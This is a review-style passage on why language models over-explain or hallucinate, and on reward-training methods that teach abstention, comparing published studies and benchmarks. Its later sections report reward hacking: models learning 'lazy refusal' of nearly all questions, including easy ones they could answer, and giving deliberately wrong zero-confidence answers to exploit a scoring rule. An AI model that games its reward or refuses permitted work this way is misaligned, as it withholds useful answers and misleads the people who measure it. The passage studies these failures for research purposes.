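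In other collections in the study, the models chose what to find out next. As a case went on, the share of their questions and tests that were relevant to the right answer fell from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Part of this decline probably occurred because harder cases lasted longer.

One of these collections is close to the owner's situation. In it, models used diagnostic tools to investigate faults in cloud computing systems, and had to name both the type of fault and the component that had failed. The best model got both right in 10% of cases, and four of the eight models never got both right. These faults had real causes that the tools could help find, so the wrong answers weren't attempts to explain noise. But with accuracy this low, an owner who asked one of these models to find the fault under the same conditions would do better to test its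 answer before rebuilding her form.

If she then received the hosting company's log, how she asked again might also matter. In the hacking cases, the models could see their own earlier answers at every step, which may have made them more likely to repeat them. She could paste all the evidence into a new conversation, leave out the first explanation, and see whether the model still names the same cause.

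## Does training cause models to explain too much?

If the owner asks a language model why sign-ups fell and it blames the form without good evidence, its training may be partly responsible. There are four likely causes, and each predicts something different:

| Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Tests and rewards that favor guessing | Models abstain less after training that gives "I don't know" no credit, and more when errors cost points |
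| Practice only on solvable problems | Models try to answer impossible or meaningless questions, even if errors cost points in training |
| Prompts that presuppose an answer | The same model invents fewer explanations when the question leaves room for "I don't know" |
| Human text with few admissions of ignorance | Models explain too much before any training by reward |

### Errors from learning to predict text

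Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such errors to both pretraining and post-training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this can produce errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing with a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. To use the language model as a classifier, count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

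Error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts with their total probability in the training text.

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of all possible errors. The model gives each of these errors a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of what it writes. But errors are only half of the test, so these mistakes add only five percentage points to the classifier's error rate. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text. If δ is small, the model gives about 10% of its probability to statements the classifier rejects. Most of that goes to errors, because there are few valid statements and each rejected one gets at most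 1/|E|.

Both corrections are usually small. Each correct birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, and pretraining tends to reduce δ because a model with a large δ could easily improve its predictions.

Birthdays are hard to predict because there is no pattern to learn. For facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The guarantee is weaker with less data. In this example, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

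The theorem allows the training text to include "I don't know", and a model that matches its training text will write this about as often as people do. But people mostly write explanations when they think they have one. A model that explains as often as they do but lacks their knowledge will explain too much. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that human text is a cause of over-explaining, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how often people publish explanations or admit ignorance.

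A finished product can avoid these errors. A program with a database of answers could answer "I don't know" to all other questions and never be wrong. Pretraining doesn't produce such a program because it would be very bad at predicting text, but in the second stage of training, developers can still change how a model answers.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined were graded this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may rate lower than a fair answer with some invented details.

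"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that new tests for made-up answers would not help much, because a model that guesses would still score better on all the other tests. It proposes adding an instruction to each question in the existing tests, such as "Answer only if you are > t confident", and stating the penalty for a mistake, which follows from the threshold formula. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) When the question states the penalty, one model can adjust its answers and do best at every threshold. If the penalty were secret, a cautious model would do best when it was high and a bold one when it was low.

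The proof about how tests are graded is correct but very simple, and it doesn't show that the tests caused any particular model to guess. Developers want high scores on these tests, but they may train their models with other rewards. Kalai and colleagues also reprint a graph from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and matched it less closely afterward. That fits their account, but many things about the training could have caused the change.

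### Explanations without an answer key

Kalai and colleagues extend their theory to open-ended replies by counting a reply as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they say it would be natural to count the number of falsehoods. Under this definition, an unsupported explanation isn't an error if it happens to be true, as when a model blames the form only because forms often break, and the form is in fact broken.

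An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, fits explanations even less well. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version doesn't define truth separately from the training documents. If a model learns from Wikipedia, any statement that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, including the correct explanation of the owner's low Tuesdays.

The argument about grading applies more easily to explanations, because it needs only a grader who gives "I don't know" the lowest score. In fact, the pressure to answer may be stronger. A grader who can't check an explanation has to judge how convincing it looks. Suppose an explanation has a 20% chance of being true and a 90% chance of convincing the grader, and that a mistake costs three points:

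If the grader knows the truth: 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

If the grader judges by plausibility: 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

A model trained with the second grader can be expected to give the explanation, even though the penalty was meant to stop it from answering when it is less than 75% confident. A stated confidence target is therefore useful for explanations only if someone can check whether they are right.

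### Practice on solvable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, come closest to a controlled experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition math problems, all of which had answers. A right answer received a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" received 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

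After the training, all four models abstained much less on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterward. The instructions explicitly allowed the models to decline, so a leading prompt can't explain the drop.

Next, they repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by, for example, deleting a key fact. Only "I don't know" earned a point on these problems. The same Qwen model now abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and two other models improved about as much. The smallest model barely changed at 10% but improved when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on ordinary math usually fell by five percentage points or less, and by up to ten on one set of 40 problems.

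The result doesn't separate the effect of scoring from the effect of problem choice, because the second round of training both added unanswerable problems and, for the first time, gave points for "I don't know". The new scoring still encouraged guessing on hard problems. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem, and the problem has a probability u of being unanswerable. Answering has an expected score of p and abstaining has an expected score of u, so the model should answer whenever p is greater than u. With a 20% chance of solving a problem and a 5% chance that it is unanswerable, the model maximizes its expected score by answering, though it will be wrong four times out of five.

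Shi and colleagues also found that the training carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are. The Qwen model abstained on 99% of these, up from 9%. They take this as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in their tests were about mathematics, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well.

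*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that compares 20 models already trained by other developers. Its questions come from 20 datasets, and more than 35,000 of them call for abstention. Some of these have false premises, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much of a drug to give it at 5 milligrams per kilogram. A small language model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels for 88% of a sample. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

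In a test of the effect of training for reasoning, two reasoning models abstained less than the ordinary models they were built from, by 24% on average. They abstained less even on math and science questions, their specialty, and often filled in a missing fact themselves. Giving them more room to reason generally improved their accuracy, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

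Both of these reasoning models learned by imitating other models' worked solutions and were not trained with rewards themselves. Practice on solvable problems is therefore a somewhat more likely explanation for their results than rewards for guessing. However, they may have copied habits that the other models learned through rewards.

Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly rose when the model learned from sample replies and then from preferences between replies. It fell in the last stage, when the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check. But for questions with missing details, abstention dropped sharply in the sample-reply stage, before any rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the samples contained few such questions. If so, adding more could help without any change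 to the rewards.

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and two pairs is a small sample. Still, the Tülu results and the math experiment both compare a model with an earlier version of itself, and in both, rewards for checkable answers reduced abstention.

### Questions that make no sense

Unanswerable math problems are quite different from the owner's question about sign-ups. Peter Gostev's test BullshitBench is closer because some of its questions ask for explanations of relations that make no sense. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one asking how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings is due to the font weight of its invoices and how much to the colors of its financial dashboards. A good reply would reject the question, as van Fraassen would.

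The current version has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense, and the final score is the average of their grades. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports that the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at the top, and GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large were at the bottom.

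By May 2026 the project's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, listed 156 configurations. The latest addition then, the chat version of GPT-5.5, clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. In Arena's account, OpenAI's best result had been GPT-5.4's 48%, so a newer model doesn't always do better.

All the models received the same questions, each of which presupposed an answer, but their scores varied. A misleading question therefore isn't enough to make every model explain nonsense. Differences in training probably account for much of the variation, but companies' training methods differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the scores which difference matters.

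Arena also reports that letting models reason longer often lowered their scores. It suggests that reasoning training teaches models "to solve whatever problem they are given", so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer. But the scoring may exaggerate this effect. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, made 25 comparisons, each between a higher and a lower reasoning setting of the same model. More reasoning helped in 8, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. It tended to hurt when it made replies longer, and the grading instructions penalize replies in which the answer outweighs the pushback.

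A longer reply with a lower grade doesn't prove that the model failed to notice the nonsense. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash remarked that "Fiduciary Intensity" isn't a standard legal term, then defined it and built a way to score it. All three judges gave the reply zero, which seems fair, since a lawyer might go on to use the made-up score. Ashita Orbis found explicit signs of recognition like this in about 6% of the failed replies, which is too few to explain the gap between 2% and 91%.

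The top-scoring model is also one of the judges. It doesn't seem to have favored its own family, because it rated Claude models slightly lower than the other two judges did. A more serious weakness is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. The test therefore can't show whether a model also rejects good why-questions.

### Do models register that evidence is missing?

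If a model's internal state reflects missing evidence and the model answers anyway, the fault lies in how it turns that state into a reply. AbstentionBench found signs of this in the reasoning models it tested, which often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, looked for the same gap in models that can watch video. They made 1,404 matched pairs of tests from simulated physics scenes. In one of each pair, the video contains enough information to answer a question about the outcome. The other is the same except for one change that makes the question unanswerable, such as a wall that hides a collision. This design catches models that always abstain. The main score is:

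Score = accuracy × (correct abstention rate − false abstention rate)

The score is zero if the difference in brackets is negative or if the model abstains equally often on answerable and unanswerable questions.

None of the 16 models did well under the ordinary prompt, which didn't mention abstaining. The best score was 0.292, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which abstained on about half of the unanswerable questions. The prompt's wording made a big difference, as it did when researchers allowed models to call a series random. When the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting abstained on 57% of the unanswerable questions, up from 10%. Its false abstentions rose only from 0.6% to 1.4%.

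Pramono and colleagues then recorded the internal activity of three small open models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from this activity whether a question was answerable, and tested it on a different kind of problem. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe's score reached 0.91, meaning it would rank a random unanswerable case above a random answerable one 91% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The probe did about as well on cases where the model had confidently made up an answer.

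A probe can pick up on something other than missing evidence, such as the wall itself. The researchers reduce this worry by testing probes on different problems from the ones they were trained on. A probe trained on hidden collisions also worked on videos with nothing hidden, where the only problem was the question. But some probes transferred weakly, with one scoring 0.57, and the reported scores are somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best layer of the model for each test after seeing the results.

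The researchers also changed Qwen's internal activity directly. While it responded to answerable questions, they added the average difference in activity between unanswerable and answerable cases. Abstention on these questions rose from 11% to 54% under the prompt that allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% under the ordinary prompt, as if the ordinary prompt blocked the signal from affecting the reply. In another model, LLaVA, the same change increased abstention under both prompts.

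So at least three small models carry information about missing evidence that often doesn't appear in their answers. Outsiders can't run the same test on closed models. The questions were also about what happens in a video, such as where a ball lands, not about why something happened. Recognizing that a wall hides a ball is probably easier than recognizing that the true cause is missing from a list.

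The effect of reasoning varied here too. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained more when it reasoned, by 4 to 13 percentage points, while the reasoning version of Qwen's larger model abstained less than the ordinary version, even though it expressed the most doubt. Pramono and colleagues suggest that the rewards used in training may explain the difference.

### Separating the causes

The best-supported finding is that rewarding models for answers to solvable problems makes them abstain less, though the evidence doesn't show whether the main cause is the scoring or the lack of unanswerable problems. Prompts clearly matter too. Adding a sentence that permits abstention can greatly increase it, but models still make up answers when the prompt allows them to abstain. The argument that training on human text makes models explain too much is mostly theoretical. Tülu abstained more after training on sample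 replies and preferences, which suggests that later training corrects a problem left by pretraining. But a model fresh from pretraining is also bad at following any instructions, so its low abstention is hard to interpret.

An experiment could separate the effect of scoring from the effect of problem choice by training four copies of one model with reinforcement learning. Two copies would practice only on answerable problems, and two on a mix that includes unanswerable ones. In each pair, one copy would lose nothing for a wrong answer and the other would lose three points. "I don't know" would always score zero.

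If scoring is the main cause, a copy trained with the penalty should still abstain even if all its training problems were solvable. If the choice of problems is the main cause, that copy should abstain on hard problems but still try to answer meaningless ones. A fifth copy could get a point for abstaining on unanswerable problems, as in the study by Shi and colleagues. Comparing it with the copy trained on the same mix without penalties would show how much of their result came from that reward.

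The researchers should then test all the copies on simulated sales figures, where they know which falls have a special cause and which are noise. Half the prompts could ask "Why did sales fall?" and half "Did anything unusual happen to sales?", to measure the effect of presupposing an answer. To test the influence of human text, they would have to pretrain small models on text with more or fewer admissions of ignorance and compare them before giving any rewards.

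## Can rewards teach a model when to abstain?

If rewards for guessing help make models explain too much, developers could try different rewards. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly with small open models. The models abstained more and made fewer errors, but they usually gave fewer right answers too, and some stopped answering altogether.

### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs a large set of questions with known answers, and it repeats four steps:

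1. The model writes several replies to one question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program, or another model, compares each reply with the known answer and gives it a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the version that most of these studies use, it then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
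4. The program adjusts the model so that replies with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment, and often adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a hard question. Two are right, three are wrong and three say "I don't know". The advantages depend on how the replies score:

| Reply | Only right answers score | Right 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −1 |
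|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.44 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.16 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −1.12 |

In the middle column, the training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as an error. In the last column, it slightly encourages that reply. If none of the eight replies were right, the model would learn nothing from the first scoring, because every reply would get the same score.

### Separate scores for errors and abstentions

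In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using the scores in the last column as rewards. They tested the models on four sets of factual questions, with and without documents to consult. For comparison, they trained other copies with a reward that treated "I don't know" as an error. The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers, and the models abstained on the rest.

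| Model | Before training (right / wrong) | Abstention counts as an error | Abstention scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Llama, without | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen, without | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

Compared with the copies in the middle column, the models that could abstain without penalty had a share of right answers 6 to 10 points lower and a share of errors 29 to 58 points lower. That is worthwhile if an error does at least a third as much harm as a right answer does good. The loss of right answers was larger on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Without documents, Qwen got 13.2% of these right with the first reward and 3.6% with the second.

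In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the scores of 1 and −1 but varied the reward for abstaining. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. For each abstention reward, the threshold formula gives the confidence above which answering is worthwhile.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
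|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

In the first row, a blind guess among four options also averages −0.5, so a model never has a reason to abstain, and neither model did. Granite's last row is much stranger. With no reward for abstaining, Granite answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. Answers that accurate average 0.43 points, more than the 0.3 it could earn by abstaining in the last row, so it should have kept giving them. Instead, it abstained on every question. The test had only about 100 questions, but chance doesn't easily explain this result.

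Qwen's last row shows a more ordinary tradeoff. Before training, when it could already choose "I don't know", it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. After training, both figures fell by about 17 points, so it lost about one right answer for each error it avoided. This helps a user who wants at least 65% confidence in an answer, but makes almost no difference to one who accepts 50%.

On open-ended math problems, rewards alone didn't teach Granite to abstain. It almost never wrote "I don't know" to begin with, so there was nothing to reward. Jha and colleagues then tried training it first on sample answers, a random 30% of which they had replaced with "I don't know". After that, it abstained on 39% of the problems and made half as many errors as the untrained model. But it got only 35% right, compared with 66% for the copy trained by rewards alone, and its error rate was only eight points lower,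 at 26% instead of 34%.

A fixed reward for abstaining also takes no account of how hard each question is. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, set the reward question by question for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that searches Wikipedia. They call the method AWA-RL. A right answer scores 1 and an error 0. If an earlier copy of the model got a training question right with probability p, abstaining on it scores:

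Reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

The "courage" factor, γ, is between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes abstaining less attractive. At γ = 0.2, abstaining earns a reward of 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time, so the model should try to answer. On a question it gets right 5% of the time, abstaining earns 0.45, so it should abstain. A further correction lowers the reward when the model abstains too often across a batch of questions and raises it when the model abstains too rarely.

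With γ = 0.2, errors fell from 44% to 28% of questions, while correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 cut errors by about as much but lowered correct answers to 48.8%. Adjusting the reward to each question therefore seems to help, at least for this model.

### Stating the required confidence in the question

A fixed reward teaches a model one threshold for abstaining, but a doctor and a quiz player need different ones. RLEC, a method by He and colleagues, trains a model to take its threshold t from the user's prompt. An earlier attempt to train a model this way failed because the model abstained equally often whatever threshold the user asked for.

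He and colleagues trace the failure to the division in step 3. Suppose a group contains four errors and four abstentions. The threshold formula penalizes an error by 1 point at a threshold of 50% and by 9 points at 90%. But once the program divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 for errors and +1 for abstentions in both cases. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

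RLEC leaves out the division. The penalties then have their full effect, which creates a new difficulty, since a few questions with very high thresholds can dominate the training. To limit this, the researchers multiply all the scores by the same factor:

Right answer: (1 − t)^b

Error: −t(1 − t)^(b − 1)

Abstention: 0

The factor doesn't affect how confident the model must be for answering to be worthwhile. At a threshold of 90%, when b is 0, a right answer scores 1 and an error scores −9. When b is 1, the scores are 0.1 and −0.9. The researchers raise b from 0 to 1 during training so that the model first learns to respond to the threshold and then its behavior stabilizes. When they kept b at 1 throughout, the model didn't respond to the threshold, and when they kept it at 0, the abstention rate swung sharply.

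They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 questions. Half were math problems. The other half came from HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs of text, modified so that some of the paragraphs needed for the answer were often missing. On eight test sets, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

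The training reduced the smaller model's accuracy only slightly. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a copy trained only for correctness. On competition math, it responded to changes of one percentage point in the threshold, and its behavior stayed steady up to a threshold of 95%, although the training thresholds went no higher than 90%.

### Scoring a stated confidence

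A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, so that users can apply their own thresholds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to do this. If c is the stated confidence, the scores are:

Right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

Wrong answer: −c²

The squared terms come from the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. An error at 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and one at 10% loses only 0.01. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is highest when c equals p, and it is then:

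p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p²

Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so the reward encourages both accuracy and honesty.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from the modified HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a copy trained only for correctness. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and how often it is right, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the copy. On math, it was 0.10, against the copy's 0.26.

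Small changes to the reward can ruin this. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried doubling the Brier terms. An honest answer then has an expected score of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0, so the model does better by giving one when the question is that hard. With a logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper, this happens whenever p is below about 65%.

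They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the modified HotpotQA with several rewards. These are the percentages of right answers, by how much of the needed evidence was there:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
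| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled Brier score did almost no harm on one set of math problems, though, and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. We can tell from the formula when giving up would bring a higher reward, but not whether a model will learn to do it.

Scoring a stated confidence amounts to testing the model at every threshold. A model that states confidence c would answer at any threshold below c and abstain at any threshold above it. With b = 1, RLEC gives a right answer 1 − t and an error −t. Adding up these scores over all thresholds from 0 to c and doubling the result gives 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)², for a right answer and −c² for an error. These are the scores in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Tan and colleagues use this connection to design other safe rewards by giving some thresholds more weight than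 others. The choice of weights affected how overconfident their trained models tended to be.

Neither approach is clearly better in practice. He and colleagues compared the two across all thresholds. Scoring confidence gave a slightly better balance of right answers and errors on the smaller model, but stating the threshold gave a slightly better balance on the larger one. The model that stated its confidence used only round values such as 0.7 or 0.8, so users couldn't control it as finely.

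### When a model stops answering

One AWA-RL experiment skipped the preliminary training that used a stronger model's examples to teach the model to search. With no reward for abstaining, the model learned to answer 49% of questions correctly. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of them. That reward should have made abstaining worthwhile only when the model expected to be right less than 5% of the time. The researchers call this behavior "lazy refusal", because writing a refusal is easier than carrying out several searches.

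*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a reward that penalizes errors can make a model less willing to answer even easy questions. Suppose 70% of the training questions are hard, and the model gets 20% of those right and 90% of the easy ones. If a correct answer scores 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0, answering everything averages −0.18 points. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.24. But the same parameters control the model's willingness to answer both kinds. If it can't yet tell them apart well, its errors on hard questions make it less willing to answer anything. This can look like progress, because the average score rises from −0.18 toward 0.

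The model could recover if the easy questions kept showing that answers pay. The trouble is that this signal fades as answers become rare. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, and m the average score when it does. The model controls s through an internal number v, with s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The expected score is s × m, and a small change in v affects it at this rate:

Effect of v on the expected score = s(1 − s) × m

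s(1 − s) falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, even if every answer would be right. With GRPO, if all the replies in a group are "I don't know", they all get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The penalty for drifting away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, even though the starting model answered nearly everything, because the penalty's pull on v contains the same factor s(1 − s) and fades at the same time. Discarding the groups without any answers and sampling new ones doesn't help either, because the developer needs more replies to get the same amount of signal.

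Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a training set on which answering everything loses points. They tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers made it answer anyway, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a second run without rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 1. This is strong evidence that the rewards for the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. In a single run with a 7B model, the probability fell just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

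Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel out the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. If a group of eight contains one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. A developer who sets a high penalty to get a threshold of 90% is then in effect training the model with a threshold of 50%.

To fix this, they propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model has to answer every question and give a confidence, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and the developer applies a threshold only when people use the model. They also recommend giving the correctness score more weight than the Brier score, and gave it twice as much in their own language-model tests. With equal weights, the expected score is p², which is almost flat near zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong on a question gains little by improving.

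With this training, the 1.5B model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a simple classifier to estimate the model's confidence from its internal activity. They didn't test whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

The simpler rewards don't always lead to total abstention. Without documents, the Qwen model in *TruthRL* gave more wrong answers than right ones on all four test sets before training, yet it still answered nearly a third of the questions afterward. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may have been easier on balance. They also point out that *TruthRL* used a penalty of 1, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the effect of a penalty that size. Anyone who trains with such a reward should track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right,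 because the average score can rise even as the model stops answering them.

### Cheaper ways to abstain

A developer can also add a filter that selects which answers to release, without changing the model's training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared such filters with the *TruthRL* reward on three models and three sets of factual questions. They adjusted each filter to answer the same share of questions as the trained model, because a model can look more reliable just by answering less.

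One filter decides whether to withhold an answer by sampling several answers and measuring how much they disagree in meaning. The original model had got wrong 84.6% of the questions this filter left unanswered, and 84.3% of those that the model trained to abstain left unanswered. So the training hadn't made the model better than a good filter at choosing when to abstain. The trained model still made fewer errors, because the training had also improved its answers.

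This suggests a simple alternative, training the model only for correctness and then adding a filter. The error rate among released answers averaged 1.5 percentage points lower with a filter based on the model's internal activity than with the *TruthRL* reward, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of that advantage came from one reasoning model, and the *TruthRL* reward did slightly better on the other two models. The two methods are therefore about equally accurate, but a developer can adjust the filter at any time. Retraining with abstention rewards between −0.5 and 0.5 usually changed the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points. Jha and colleagues saw much larger changes over a similar range, and it isn't clear why.

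Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared several methods on Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 65% and 85%. A right answer scored 1 − t, an error −t and an abstention 0. These are the results on 2,000 trivia questions:

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that states the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
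| Best of four kinds of reward training | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Filter using the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Filter trained on right and wrong answers | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0 |

The prompt did worst because the model kept answering most questions however high the threshold. The filter in the third row works by prompting the original model to judge whether its answer is true, then correcting the resulting confidence using 500 questions with known answers. Without that correction, this filter scored −0.075. The trained filter did best. Its three training runs took less than two hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for twelve runs of reward training.

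The study doesn't rule out teaching abstention with rewards. Its reward training used only 504 questions, a quarter as many as the filter was trained on, and the results varied a lot between runs. But someone with one computer and a few days would probably do better to train a filter.

Prompting also did poorly in another comparison. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on Llama3-8B with the same questions and documents, scoring each by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Prompting the model to abstain when unsure scored 2.2, training it to imitate suitable abstentions scored 14.5, and the *TruthRL* reward scored 21.9. Their own reward combines a Brier penalty with a reward for abstaining that rises when the model's other attempts at the same question fail. It scored 21.8 with Llama, no better than *TruthRL*, but 20.9 with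 Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 15.4 for *TruthRL*.

### New questions

The owner's question won't resemble anything in these training sets, so it matters how well learned abstention carries over to unfamiliar questions. In the *CalibraRL* study, a model trained on trivia questions scored 9.7 on a dataset of questions people had typed into a search engine, while a model trained on that dataset scored 14.4. On HotpotQA, the trivia-trained model scored −1.4, meaning it gave more wrong answers than right ones, while a model trained on HotpotQA scored 5.1.

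Stated confidence also gets worse on unfamiliar questions, but it remains useful. The model in *Beyond Binary Rewards* had a calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on six other datasets. On those six, a copy trained only for correctness had an error of 0.46, and the original model, before either kind of training, had an error of 0.40. The first model was no less accurate than the other two.

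RLEC did well on math and poorly on obscure facts. Of the eight test sets, SimpleQA had the hardest facts, and the larger model got only 8% of them right when it had to answer. Its accuracy there fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 percentage points. If every answer had been wrong, the shortfall would have been 45 points. The model abstained more than a copy trained only for correctness, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable.

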